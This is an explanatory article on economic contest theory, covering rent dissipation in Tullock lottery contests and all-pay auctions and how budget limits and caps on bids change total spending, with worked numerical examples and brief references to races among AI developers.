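# Budget Limits and Risk Aversion as Brakes on Spending in Contests and AI Races

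## Why many contestants are expected to spend the whole prize

In economics, a contest is a situation where rivals spend money or effort to win something that only one of them can have, and the losers do not get their spending back. Examples include lobbying campaigns, lawsuits, elections, patent races and wars. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón distinguishes contests from ordinary trade because the parties fight over who owns something, for instance by buying weapons or hiring lawyers, instead of exchanging it. Economists often call the prize a rent, meaning a gain from a privileged position that open competition would have eroded, and they call the effort to get it rent seeking.

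Much of the theory concerns the dissipation ratio D, which is the contestants' total spending divided by the value of the prize, V. Dissipation is full when D equals 1 and partial when D is lower. The standard result is that D gets close to 1 when there are many contestants. If companies or states racing for a lead in AI behaved this way, a large number of them would together spend about as much on the race as the lead is worth, so it matters whether budget limits or risk aversion would stop them sooner.

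### Where the idea came from

In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1% of its national product. He counted only the loss from purchases that high prices discourage, and left out the monopolist's profit because it merely moves money from customers to owners. In his introduction to Gordon Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Charles Rowley recounts that Tullock recoiled from so low a figure and tried to work out why he thought it was wrong. Tullock's answer, published in 1967 in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted 2008), was that people will spend real resources trying to get a monopoly profit.

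His analogy was theft, which Hillman and Long (2017) spell out in *Rent Seeking*. The theft only moves money from victim to thief. But by then many would-be thieves have spent time and equipment on planning, and those resources are lost whoever succeeds.

In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a 1974 draft of his 1975 article, Posner supposed that ten firms with equal chances seek a monopoly worth $1 million. Each spends $100,000, so together they spend the full value of the prize, which is called full dissipation. The winner looks hugely profitable, while the other nine firms' spending mostly goes unnoticed, which Posner thought was why economists had overlooked these costs. He came close to assuming full dissipation, because he took it that competition drives the expected profit from seeking a monopoly down to zero. Tullock's 1980 model of a contest derives spending from each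 contestant's own calculation, and the resulting total is slightly different.

### The lottery contest

Think of a raffle. Each dollar buys one ticket, contestants may buy as many as they like, and somebody draws a single winning ticket from the hat. A contestant's chance of winning is then its share of total spending. Write x_i for what contestant i spends and X for the total. The contestant's average payoff is

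(x_i / X) × V − x_i.

Now hold the others' spending fixed at T, so that X = x_i + T. An extra dollar from contestant i changes its payoff by

T × V / (x_i + T)² − 1.

As long as this is positive, another dollar is worth spending. The contestant stops where it reaches zero, at x_i = √(T × V) − T. That is its best response to the others. (If the others already spend V or more between them, the best response is to spend nothing.)

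Suppose there are n identical contestants, each spending x. Then T = (n − 1)x and X = nx, and the stopping condition becomes (n − 1)xV / (nx)² = 1. Solving it gives x = (n − 1)V/n². Total spending is n times that, or (n − 1)V/n, so

D = (n − 1)/n.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no contestant can gain by changing only its own spending. For example, with two contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 25 in equilibrium. If one spends 25, the other makes an average profit of 25 by also spending 25, compared with 24.4 by spending 20 and 24.5 by spending 30.

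| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

In a lottery contest, total spending rises with the number of contestants. Each new ticket lowers the value of every ticket already bought, including the buyer's own. A contestant who holds half the tickets bears half of that loss and stops buying early, while one who holds a hundredth bears little of it and keeps buying until total spending is almost V. Five contestants already spend 80% of the prize, and Posner's ten firms would spend $90,000 each, or $900,000 in all.

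Unequal contestants spend less. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, allow one contestant's money to be more effective than another's. If one of two rivals' dollars count for three times as much as the other's, D falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and it approaches zero as the gap widens. But the effect fades as the number of contestants of each type grows, because the most effective type comes to account for nearly all the spending. They also point out that a contest may have few contestants because an entry fee keeps others out. The fees are part of what people spend on the prize, so counting them brings D back up.

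### More decisive contests

In a raffle, someone who outspends a rival two to one still loses a third of the time. Many contests are less forgiving. Tullock's general version raises each contestant's spending to a power r, the decisiveness of the contest, before taking shares. With r = 2, the same two-to-one advantage wins four times in five. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, give the equilibrium, in which each contestant spends r(n − 1)V/n², so that

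D = r(n − 1)/n.

A low r limits total spending. At r = 0.5, contestants together spend no more than half the prize, however many there are, setting aside any entry costs.

The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and about 1.11 for ten. At that boundary D is exactly 1. Above it, the formula no longer gives an equilibrium. With r = 3, two contestants and a prize of 100, it gives 75 each, or 150 in all, which for some years looked like a case of people spending more than the prize is worth. But each contestant would be paying 75 for an even chance of 100, and would do better to spend nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that in the true equilibrium contestants choose their spending at random, and the average total never exceeds V. Anyone can spend nothing and get nothing,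 so nobody's average payoff can be negative in equilibrium. Average payoffs add up to V minus average total spending, so that total can't be more than V.

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins for certain and everyone pays what they spent. This contest has no equilibrium in which each contestant spends a fixed amount. If two contestants both plan to spend 40, either would gain by spending 41. They keep outbidding each other until one would rather drop out, and the other is then spending far more than it needs to. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) derives the equilibrium, in which the chance that a contestant spends no more than x is (x/V) raised to the power 1/(n − 1).

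With two contestants and a prize of 100, each contestant is equally likely to spend any sum from 0 to 100. Someone who spends 30 beats the rival 30% of the time and so wins 30 on average, which equals the amount spent. Every other sum in that range also breaks even on average, so contestants are willing to randomise. Each spends 50 on average, so average total spending is 100. With ten contestants, each spends 10 on average, and the average total is again 100. The total in a single contest between two rivals can be anything from 0 to 200, but the average total equals the prize, V, for any number of contestants from two upwards.

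Full dissipation can occur with few contestants, but they must value the prize equally. Suppose one rival values it at 100 and the other at 50. In the equilibrium that Hillman and Long describe, the first has no reason to spend more than 50 and spends 25 on average. The second stays out half the time and spends 12.5 on average. Together they spend an average of 37.5, which is less than even the lower valuation.

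### Spending is not the same as harm

The ratio D measures only how much the contestants spend relative to the prize. Early writers used it roughly as the share of the prize that goes to waste, but it doesn't measure what happens to the money after it is spent.

Some of this spending buys useful things. Posner's example was the American airlines of the time, whose regulator held fares high. Unable to compete on price, they competed on service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers benefited from the better service, but by less than it cost. Tullock insisted that most competition makes society richer, even when it ruins particular firms, and he wanted to keep the term "rent seeking" for lobbying that makes society poorer. He thought a patent race could lead to either too much spending or too little. Rivals waste money by duplicating one another's research, but a researcher with a one-in-three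 chance of being first will spend no more than a third of the patent's value, so the work may go too slowly.

The harm from a contest can also exceed what the contestants spend on it. Tullock gave the example of a city that wants to favour its bus drivers. An open gift of cash would annoy voters, so the city creates jobs for drivers by running nearly empty buses. The drivers' gain is modest, so they spend only a modest amount on lobbying, but the public also pays for the buses.

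### Why is there so little lobbying?

Interest groups seem to spend far less than the favours at stake are worth, whereas these models predict that they would spend comparable sums. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* (2006) quotes an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann that $192,000 of contributions from the American sugar industry in 1985 decided a House vote worth more than $5 billion in subsidies over five years. The contributions were about 0.004% of the prize. An industry also spends on politics in other ways, but even a hundred times as much spending would leave D below half a percent. Tullock had noticed the gap by 1972, and remarked that full dissipation can "explain too much".

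His two main explanations were political accountability and free riding. Voters punish visible handouts, so favours have to take roundabout forms like the empty buses, and the prizes are smaller than they look. Most lobbying is also done by groups whose members all benefit whether or not they contribute. This free riding can reduce spending drastically. If two groups of 1,000 people compete for a policy worth 100 to each member of the winning side, Hillman and Ursprung's formula gives total spending of 50, for a prize worth 100,000 to the winning group. But the formula assumes that each further unit of effort costs a member the same as the last. As Hillman and Long note, if effort gets more costly as a member does more of it, more members contribute and bigger groups put in more.

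Others doubt that there is much of a paradox. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argue that campaign contributions are not a way of buying policy. In their 2003 version, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, they report that only one in four earlier studies supported the popular idea that contributions buy legislators' votes, and that the link nearly vanishes after allowing for fixed differences between legislators and between constituencies. If so, the sugar industry did not buy $5 billion with its $192,000. In Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* (2013), Ansolabehere also argued that politics does offer gains, but that they are roughly in line with the returns on other investments. Because low spending on lobbying has so many possible explanations, it is weak evidence that tight budgets or caution hold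 contestants back.

### Two assumptions

Still, budget limits and risk aversion might restrain spending, and the models above leave both out. Posner explicitly assumes that his ten firms are indifferent to risk and have constant costs when he concludes that each will spend $100,000.

The model assumes that contestants are indifferent to risk, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. In the ten-contestant lottery, each contestant pays 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100. It loses 9 nine times out of ten and gains 91 the other time, for an average gain of 1.

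Economists use a utility function u to assign a level of satisfaction to each level of wealth. A person is risk-averse if u flattens as wealth rises, so that an extra dollar means less to them when they are rich than when they are poor, and losing a sum hurts more than gaining the same sum pleases. Suppose u is the square root of wealth, and someone with 100 can toss a coin to win 44 or lose 36. They end with 144 or 64, which gives a utility of 12 or 8, an average of 10. Keeping the 100 also gives a utility of 10, so they are indifferent to the toss even though it would raise their wealth to 104 on average. The difference of 4 is the risk premium, the most they would pay to remove the gamble's risk. A contest is also a gamble, so risk aversion changes what a contestant will pay to enter it. *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) treats the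 question of how much of the prize a large field of dissimilar, risk-averse players would spend as still open.

The other assumption is constant costs, by which Posner meant that the inputs used to win a monopoly, such as lawyers' time, do not get more expensive as firms demand more of them. The lottery model makes the same assumption about funds. Spending enters the payoff as −x_i, so the last dollar costs no more to raise than the first, and contestants can always raise another. Two rivals for a prize of 100 must each be able to raise 25 on those terms, and a rival with a lower budget limit has to stop before it wants to.

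## Fixed budgets when the chance of winning is proportional to spending

Suppose every contestant in the lottery contest has the same budget limit, b, and cannot borrow to spend more. The limit lowers total spending only if b is less than the amount contestants want to spend.

Without budget limits, each of n identical contestants spends (n − 1)V/n² to compete for a prize worth V, and a limit above that amount doesn't change their spending. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) uses three contestants and a prize of 180. In theory, each contestant will spend 40, whether they each have 90, 180 or 540 available.

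If b is lower than that sum, each contestant spends exactly b. Suppose the others all do so, spending (n − 1)b between them. For a contestant who also spends b, an extra dollar would change its payoff by

(n − 1)V / (n²b) − 1,

which is positive whenever b is less than (n − 1)V/n². The contestant would like to go on spending, and it can't. (Each further dollar is worth less than the one before, so if a dollar is worth spending at b, it was worth spending at every lower sum too.) Each contestant therefore spends the smaller of b and (n − 1)V/n², and

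D = the smaller of nb/V and (n − 1)/n.

With a prize of 100 and a limit of 10 each, this gives:

| Contestants | Each spends without a limit | Each spends with the limit | Total without a limit | Total with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 10 | 87.5 | 80 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 95 | 95 |

The limit removes 60% of the spending when there are two contestants, less than a tenth when there are eight, and none when there are nine or more. Its effect shrinks because each added contestant can spend another 10, and everyone wants to spend less when there are more contestants. Even a limit of 1 has no effect once there are 99 contestants, who together spend 99.

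The limit binds only while the contestants' combined funds, nb, are less than (n − 1)V/n, which is almost V in a large field. So with many equally funded contestants, dissipation stays partial only if their combined funds stay below the value of the prize. That is unlikely if each newcomer brings its own money, but it could happen if they all draw on one pool. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the contestants split a pool of 60 equally. Two contestants have 30 each and want to spend only 25, so the total is 50. Three have 20 each and spend all of it, and the total stays at 60 however many more join, because each newcomer only makes everyone's share smaller. With a pool of 100 or more, the limits would never bind.

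*Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) shows that total spending in large contests without budget limits nearly equals the value of the prize, even if contestants differ, provided that effort has diminishing or constant returns and that the first dollar of effort has only a finite effect. The last condition fails when decisiveness r is below 1. Total spending in a large contest can also fall short of the prize's value if the contestants' combined budgets are too small.

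Contestants benefit from a common limit. With budgets of 10, five rivals each have the same one-in-five chance of winning as they would with unlimited funds, but each spends 10 instead of 16, which raises its average profit from 4 to 10. Each would still spend more if it could, so they could not get the same result by merely promising to spend less.

### Adding up shares

Rivals rarely have equal funds. When budgets differ, each contestant's spending depends on what all the others spend, so a contest with many contestants means solving many equations at once. The calculation can be simplified because only the others' total spending matters to each contestant.

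Let Y be total spending by everyone, and x the part that comes from one contestant. Its rivals spend Y − x. If x is its best response to them, then

x = √((Y − x)V) − (Y − x).

Adding Y − x to both sides gives Y = √((Y − x)V), and squaring gives Y² = (Y − x)V. Rearranged, this is

x/Y = 1 − Y/V.

When total spending is Y and the prize is V, a contestant with ample funds wants its share of spending to be 1 − Y/V. If the prize is 100 and the total is 80, it wants a fifth of the total. Cornes and Hartley call this a share function and describe its logic as replacement. If one contestant's spending is removed from the total, its best response to the remaining spending is to put the same amount back.

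A contestant with a budget limit b_i can't have a share larger than b_i/Y. Its share is therefore the smaller of b_i/Y and 1 − Y/V. In equilibrium the shares add up to 1, which gives one equation with one unknown, Y.

The equation has exactly one solution. Both b_i/Y and 1 − Y/V fall as Y rises, so the sum of the shares falls too. The sum is close to n when Y is close to zero, because every contestant wants nearly all the tickets, and it is zero when Y reaches V, because nobody wants any. It therefore equals 1 exactly once in between. Yamazaki (2008), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure‐Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, proved that there is a single equilibrium even if contestants also differ in how much they value the prize and in how effective their spending is. Yamazaki's later, simpler proof in *On the Unique Existence of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium in Smooth Asymmetric Contests*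 uses share functions cut off at the budget, as here. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) applies the same method to contestants with different costs.

Contestants may not know how much money their rivals have. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* (Ewerhart and Quartieri, 2019) shows that an equilibrium still exists under the usual assumptions about costs and returns if every contestant has some money, and gives conditions under which it is the only one. An equilibrium may not exist if a contestant has no money. Suppose this is true of one of two rivals, and a coin toss decides the winner when neither spends. The other rival can win for certain by spending any positive sum, but half that sum would also win, so no sum is best and there is no equilibrium.

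### One rich contestant, or several

Take a prize of 100 and five contestants. Without limits they spend 16 each, or 80 in total. Now suppose four of them have only 5 each, while the other has as much as it wants. The shares add up to 1 when

4 × 5/Y + (1 − Y/100) = 1,

so Y² = 2,000 and Y is 44.7. The four poor contestants spend 20 between them and the rich one spends 24.7, which is more than it would spend if everyone were rich. It wins 55% of the time.

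If three contestants have 5 each and two are unconstrained, the condition becomes

3 × 5/Y + 2 × (1 − Y/100) = 1.

This rearranges to Y² − 50Y − 750 = 0, and Y is 62.1. The two rich contestants spend 23.5 each. Having a second well-funded contestant raises the total by more than 17, though the number of contestants is the same. The whole range looks like this:

| Unconstrained contestants (of five) | Each of them spends | Total spending |
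|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 76.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |

By the time three of the five are unconstrained, the contest has recovered most of the spending that the limits removed.

A floor lies behind these numbers. Suppose m contestants are unconstrained. Each of them holds a share of 1 − Y/V, which is the same as 1 − D. Their shares together can't exceed 1, so m(1 − D) is at most 1, and

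D ≥ (m − 1)/m.

With two unconstrained contestants, total spending uses up at least half the prize. With five it uses up at least 80%, and with ten at least 90%. These minimums hold however many other contestants there are and however poor they are. Any spending by the poorer contestants pushes D, the share of the prize used up, above the minimum. This assumes that the unconstrained contestants value the prize equally and that their money is equally effective.

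Cornes and Hartley prove a ceiling of the same form for contests without budget limits where rivals' money may differ in effectiveness. If n contestants are active, D can't exceed (n − 1)/n. This ceiling also holds under budget limits, because no contestant's share is greater than 1 − D and the shares add up to 1, so n(1 − D) must be at least 1. Dissipation therefore lies between a floor set by the number of unconstrained contestants and a ceiling set by the number of active ones. With two rich contestants and three poor ones, it must be between 50% and 80%, and in the example above it is 62%.

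A contestant spends Y(1 − Y/V) if it can afford to, where Y is total spending and V is the value of the prize. This amount peaks at V/4, when total spending is half the prize, so a contestant with a budget of at least a quarter of the prize's value is never constrained. The requirement is lower when there are more contestants, and among ten equal contestants a budget of 9% of the prize is enough. For AI developers, this makes the number of well-funded firms more informative than how little money the other firms have.

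Unequal budgets also change how much can be inferred about total spending from combined funds. Suppose one contestant has 1,000 and twenty others have 1 each. Together they have more than ten times the value of the prize, yet they spend only 44.7, the same total as with four poor rivals holding 5 each, because the rich contestant has no reason to spend most of its money. At a total of 90, no contestant wants to spend more than 9, a tenth of the total. Spending can therefore reach 90 only if the contestants' budgets add up to at least 90 when no more than 9 is counted from each. Dissipation is certainly partial if combined funds are below V, and may still be partial if they are above V, depending on how many contestants hold the money.

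This helps explain the finding in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) that total spending may be less than the value of the prize even when new rivals can enter. Newcomers with little money raise the total, but not by much. If twenty more contestants with budgets of 1 each joined the contest above, total spending would rise from 44.7 to 63.2.

The poor contestants still make a profit, because each dollar spent in a raffle returns V/Y on average, whoever spends it, and Y is below V. With one rich contestant and four poor ones, the average return is 2.24 per dollar, so a poor contestant who spends 5 can expect to win 11.2. Its profit of 6.2 is higher than the 4 it would make if all five had ample funds. The low limit shared by the four works like the common limit described earlier. But if only one of the five has a limit of 5, its profit falls from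 4 to 1.5.

### How rivals respond to someone else's limit

A limit on one contestant changes what the others want to spend. If a contestant's rivals spend S between them, its best response, as before, is √(SV) − S. With a prize of 100:

| Rivals spend | Best response | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 31.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 40 | 23.2 | 63.2 |
| 64 | 16 | 80 |
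| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The best response rises until S is V/4 and falls after that. At the peak, the contestant spends as much as all its rivals combined and so wins half the time. *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (Klunover and Morgan, 2019) gives the general rule for two contestants, taken from work by Huseyin Yildirim. When its rival spends more, a contestant who is ahead also spends more, and one who is behind spends less.

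Rivals' spending has two opposite effects on how much a contestant spends. It makes each ticket less valuable, which discourages buying. It also leaves the contestant with a smaller fraction of the tickets, which encourages buying because each new ticket then devalues fewer of its own. This is also why contestants in a large field keep buying for longer. When the rivals spend almost nothing, a contestant already wins nearly every time and further spending would mostly devalue its own tickets, so it spends more only if the rivals do. Once the rivals hold most of the tickets, further spending by them mainly lowers the value of each ticket, so the contestant buys fewer.

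In a contest between two equals, a limit on one makes both spend less. Without a limit, each spends 25. If one has only 10, the other cuts its spending to 21.6, and if one has only 1, the other spends 9 and wins 90% of the time. Among five equals, who each have a one-in-five chance of winning, a limit on one makes the others spend more. If one has to cut its spending from 16 to 5, the other four each raise theirs from 16 to 17.9. Together they replace 7.6 of the 11 that the limit removed, so total spending falls only from 80 to 76.6. In a larger contest, the others replace a larger share of the lost spending. If one of ten equals drops out, its spending of 9 is lost, but the others add back 7.9 in total.

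Tightening the budgets of poor contestants can first raise and then lower a rich rival's spending. In the earlier example of one rich contestant facing four poor ones, the rich contestant spends 16 when the poor ones have 16 each. It spends 25 when they have 6.25 each. When they have only 1 each, it spends 16 again, but now wins 80% of the time.

The limit does not raise total spending in any of these cases. A lower budget reduces a constrained contestant's share at any given total, so the shares add up to 1 at a lower total. Rivals may make up part of the reduction but never all of it. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that a cap on spending can increase total spending in an all-pay auction between two bidders, but not in a lottery.

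Che and Gale show that when contestants have budget limits, a less decisive contest (one with a lower r) can lead to more dissipation than a more decisive one. An example with unequal budgets suggests how this might happen. In a lottery contest for a prize of 100, a rich contestant whose only rival has a budget of 10 will spend 21.6, for a total of 31.6. If the highest spender were certain to win, the rich contestant would never need to spend more than slightly over 10, and the total could barely exceed 20.

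All this assumes that contestants can adjust their spending by small amounts, but much spending comes in lumps. Klunover and Morgan give the example of a country that could contain an overseas crisis with a few aircraft, but might need an aircraft carrier to get them there and maintain them. In one of their cases, two equal contestants can each spend either nothing or at least some minimum sum. If the prize is 100 and the minimum is slightly above 50, neither spends anything, because turning an even chance into a certainty is worth only 50. If the minimum is slightly below 50, both pay it, and together they spend nearly the value of the prize. Small differences in funds could then have large effects. With a minimum of 49, two rivals who can each raise 49 spend 98 in all, while two who can each raise only 48 spend nothing.

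### When one bidder values the prize more

In the examples so far, rivals value the prize equally. Grossmann and Dietl (2012), in *Asymmetric contests with liquidity constraints*, study two bidders who value it differently and may be short of funds because capital markets are imperfect. They find that total spending is lower if at least one bidder is constrained, even though the low-valuation bidder may spend more than it would without constraints. The effect on competitive balance, meaning how close the bidders' chances of winning are, depends on which bidder is constrained. A tighter limit on the low-valuation bidder can increase that bidder's profit.

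The best-response curve accounts for all of this. Let one bidder value the prize at 100 and the other at 50, and treat the shortage of funds as a fixed budget limit:

| Budget limit | High-valuation bidder spends | Low-valuation bidder spends | Total | Low-valuation bidder's chance of winning | Low-valuation bidder's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33% | 5.6 |
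| 6.25 on the low-valuation bidder | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 25% | 6.25 |
| 1 on the low-valuation bidder | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 4 |
| 18 on the high-valuation bidder | 18 | 12 | 30 | 40% | 8 |
| 12.5 on the high-valuation bidder | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 2 on the high-valuation bidder | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% | 32 |

A spending limit can raise the low-valuation bidder's profit. Because this bidder is behind, its rival is on the rising part of the best-response curve and cuts spending when the low-valuation bidder does. A limit of 6.25 lowers the low-valuation bidder's spending by 4.9 and its average winnings by only 4.2, so its profit rises from 5.6 to 6.25. The gain comes entirely from the rival's spending cut, because the limit would have reduced the low-valuation bidder's profit to 4.7 if the high-valuation bidder had kept spending 22.2. In this example, any limit between about 2.8 and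 11.1 leaves the low-valuation bidder better off than having unlimited funds.

The low-valuation bidder could not get this gain by simply choosing to spend 6.25. Once the high-valuation bidder had cut its spending to 18.75, the low-valuation bidder would want to spend 11.9, and its rival would expect that. The budget limit makes the low-valuation bidder's restraint believable, so the gain depends on the rival knowing about the limit. If the limit is secret, the bidder is still constrained, but its rival does not cut spending in response.

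More money for a constrained low-valuation bidder always brings the two bidders' chances of winning closer together, because that bidder starts from behind. Grossmann and Dietl find no such rule for the high-valuation bidder. A moderate limit on the high-valuation bidder evens up the contest. The low-valuation bidder is on the falling part of its own curve, so it spends more when its rival spends less, and at a limit of 12.5 their chances are equal. A tighter limit puts the low-valuation bidder ahead, and below about 5.6 its lead is larger than the high-valuation bidder's lead was without a limit. The high-valuation bidder does not gain from its own limit in this example, where its profit is 44.4 without a limit and 37.5 with a limit of 12.5.

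Earlier contests can also create budget limits. Suppose two equal rivals start with 30 each and compete twice for a prize of 100. If they spend 25 each in the first round, as they would in a single contest, the loser enters the second with 5 and the winner with 105. The loser then spends its 5 and the winner spends 17.4, so total spending falls from 50 in the first round to 22.4 in the second, and the winner of the first round wins again 78% of the time. Grossmann, in *Endogenous Liquidity Constraints in a Dynamic Contest*, analyses two consecutive contests of this kind between bidders with unequal valuations and finds that the prospect of a future shortage has only a marginal effect on competition in the first contest, with most of the effect coming in the second. Grossmann and Hottiger (2020), in *Liquidity constraints and the formation of unbalanced contests*, also let the winner reinvest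 its prize, so one rival may be short of funds when the other has more to spend.

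## Spending limits when the highest spender wins

Budget limits can have different effects in an all-pay auction, where equal contestants without limits together spend the full value of the prize on average. Suppose each of n contestants has the same limit, b, and a random draw settles ties.

If b is less than V/n, every contestant spends b. Each has a one-in-n chance of winning V, so its average profit is V/n − b, which is positive. Anyone who spent less would lose for certain, and nobody can spend more. Total spending is nb, so

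D = nb/V.

With a prize of 100 and a limit of 10, two contestants spend a total of 20 and five spend 50, the same as in a lottery contest with that limit. Nine contestants spend 90, slightly more than the 88.9 they would spend in the lottery contest, where each would choose to spend less than 10.

If b is more than V/n, contestants would lose money on average if they all spent b, so they randomise instead. With two contestants and a limit of 60, each spends 60 80% of the time and otherwise picks a random sum between 0 and 20. A contestant who spends 60 wins outright 20% of the time and ties the rest of the time, so it wins 60% of the time overall and breaks even. One who spends 15 wins 15% of the time and also breaks even. Nobody spends 40, because it would win no more often than 20 does. Each contestant spends 50 on average, so the average total is 100 and dissipation is full. The limit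 only rules out the most extreme totals, lowering the maximum from 200 to 120.

The same holds for more than two contestants if they all behave alike. They are then willing to spend sums close to zero, which almost never win, so their average profit must be zero and their total spending must average V. But three or more contestants may not behave alike. With ten contestants and a limit of 30, there is also an equilibrium in which three spend 30 each and seven stay out, for a total of 90. Each of the three gets an average return of 33.3, but if a fourth joined them, the average return would fall to 25, less than the 30 each had spent.

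### A cap that raises total spending

In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale found that a legal limit on each lobbyist's campaign contributions can increase the total given when lobbyists value the prize differently. In their model, two lobbyists want the same favour, and the politician grants it to whoever spends more.

Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, work through an example where the stronger lobbyist values the prize at 8 and the weaker one values it at 2. Applying Che and Gale's results to other caps gives:

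| Cap on each lobbyist | Stronger spends on average | Weaker spends on average | Average total | Weaker lobbyist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |

Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist would never spend more than 2, and the stronger one could always win by spending slightly more than 2. This threat deters the weaker lobbyist, which spends nothing three times out of four. The stronger lobbyist can then spend only 1 on average. Che and Gale call this pre-emption.

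If the cap, m, is below 1, the weaker lobbyist can guarantee at least a tie by spending m. A tie is worth 1 to it, half the prize of 2, which is more than m. So it always spends m, and the stronger lobbyist has to do the same or lose. Total spending is then 2m, which is above the uncapped average of 1.25 for any cap between 0.625 and 1. Lowering the cap from 1.01 to 0.99 therefore raises average total spending from 1.25 to 1.98.

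A cap of 0.9 cuts the stronger lobbyist's average profit from 6 to 3.1 and raises the weaker one's from zero to 0.1. The favour also goes more often to the lobbyist who values it less, so its average value to the winner falls from 7.25 to 5.

Che and Gale noted that real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had restricted contributions. This fits their prediction, but they did not consider it conclusive, because other things changed over those years and donors could get around the limits by giving to political parties.

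### The dispute over caps

The result depends on the model's assumptions. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* (Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela, 2002) studies bidders who each know their own valuation but not their rivals'. If each further unit of bidding costs no more than the last, a cap never raises the average bid, however many bidders there are. If each further unit costs more than the last (convex costs), a cap can raise the average bid when there are enough bidders.

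In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) questioned whether caps are ever completely rigid, because lobbyists may be able to exceed them by risking punishment or by switching to less efficient ways of spending. They added a non-rigid cap to Che and Gale's original model and found that it does reduce contributions.

The reason is that each lobbyist in effect chooses how much cost to bear. If both face the same rules, the one who bears more cost also contributes more and wins. The cap doesn't change this, so each lobbyist bears the same costs as before, and together these average 1.25 when the valuations are 8 and 2. But some of that money now goes on penalties or ways around the cap. If each dollar given above 0.8 costs a lobbyist three dollars, someone willing to bear a cost of 2 contributes only 1.2, and average total contributions fall from 1.25 to 0.95.

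Olszewski and Siegel point out that this is puzzling, because a cap that is very expensive to exceed is almost the same as a rigid one. If each dollar above 0.8 costs a hundred dollars, average contributions fall to about 0.80, but if exceeding 0.8 is impossible, they rise to 1.6. The results differ because only the first rule lets the stronger lobbyist slightly outspend the weaker one and so scare it off.

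In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (2006), Che and Gale accepted this argument for lobbyists with equal costs, then considered lobbyists whose costs differ, for example because one is better at raising funds. They showed that total costs rise after what they call an equalising shift, which is any change that makes it more expensive for the stronger lobbyist to match a contribution that costs the weaker one a given amount.

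If both lobbyists value the prize equally, their combined costs average what it would cost the stronger one to match the most the weaker one would contribute. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each, and raising a dollar costs the weaker lobbyist 1 but the stronger one only 0.5. The weaker lobbyist would contribute at most 100, which the stronger one could match at a cost of 50, so their combined costs average 50.

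If a cap of 60 is added, with a fine of one dollar for each dollar above it, the weaker lobbyist's highest worthwhile contribution falls to 80, which comes with a fine of 20. To match it, the stronger lobbyist must also raise 100 dollars, at a cost of 50, so total costs don't change. If the penalty is instead a risk of prison, which both lobbyists dislike as much as a cost of 1 for each dollar above the cap, the weaker one would still go up to 80. Matching that would cost the stronger one 40 for the money and 20 for the risk, because being good at raising money makes a fine easier to bear but not the risk of prison. Total costs therefore rise to 60.

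Che and Gale also considered lobbyists who can use their own effort in place of money. If the stronger lobbyist relies more on money, a cap may restrict only that lobbyist, in which case total costs rise again. So Kaplan and Wettstein's objection holds when rivals have the same costs or when the penalty is a fine, but not when the cap reduces the stronger side's advantage.

### Why the number of contestants matters

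Olszewski and Siegel studied bid caps in contests with many contestants and many prizes, such as competition for college places. They found that a binding cap always lowers the total amount bid in a large enough contest if costs are linear or concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs no more than the one before.

Che and Gale's result depends on two rivals facing very different opposition. The weaker lobbyist faces a rival who always spends, while the stronger faces one who usually stays out, so lowering the cap slightly can bring the weaker lobbyist in all at once. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same rivals, so a slightly lower cap changes the behaviour of only a few people near the margin of competing. Olszewski and Siegel suggest that uncertainty plays the same role in the model of Gavious and colleagues. Bidders in that model are alike before they learn their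 own valuations, so they face the same competition even if there are only a few of them.

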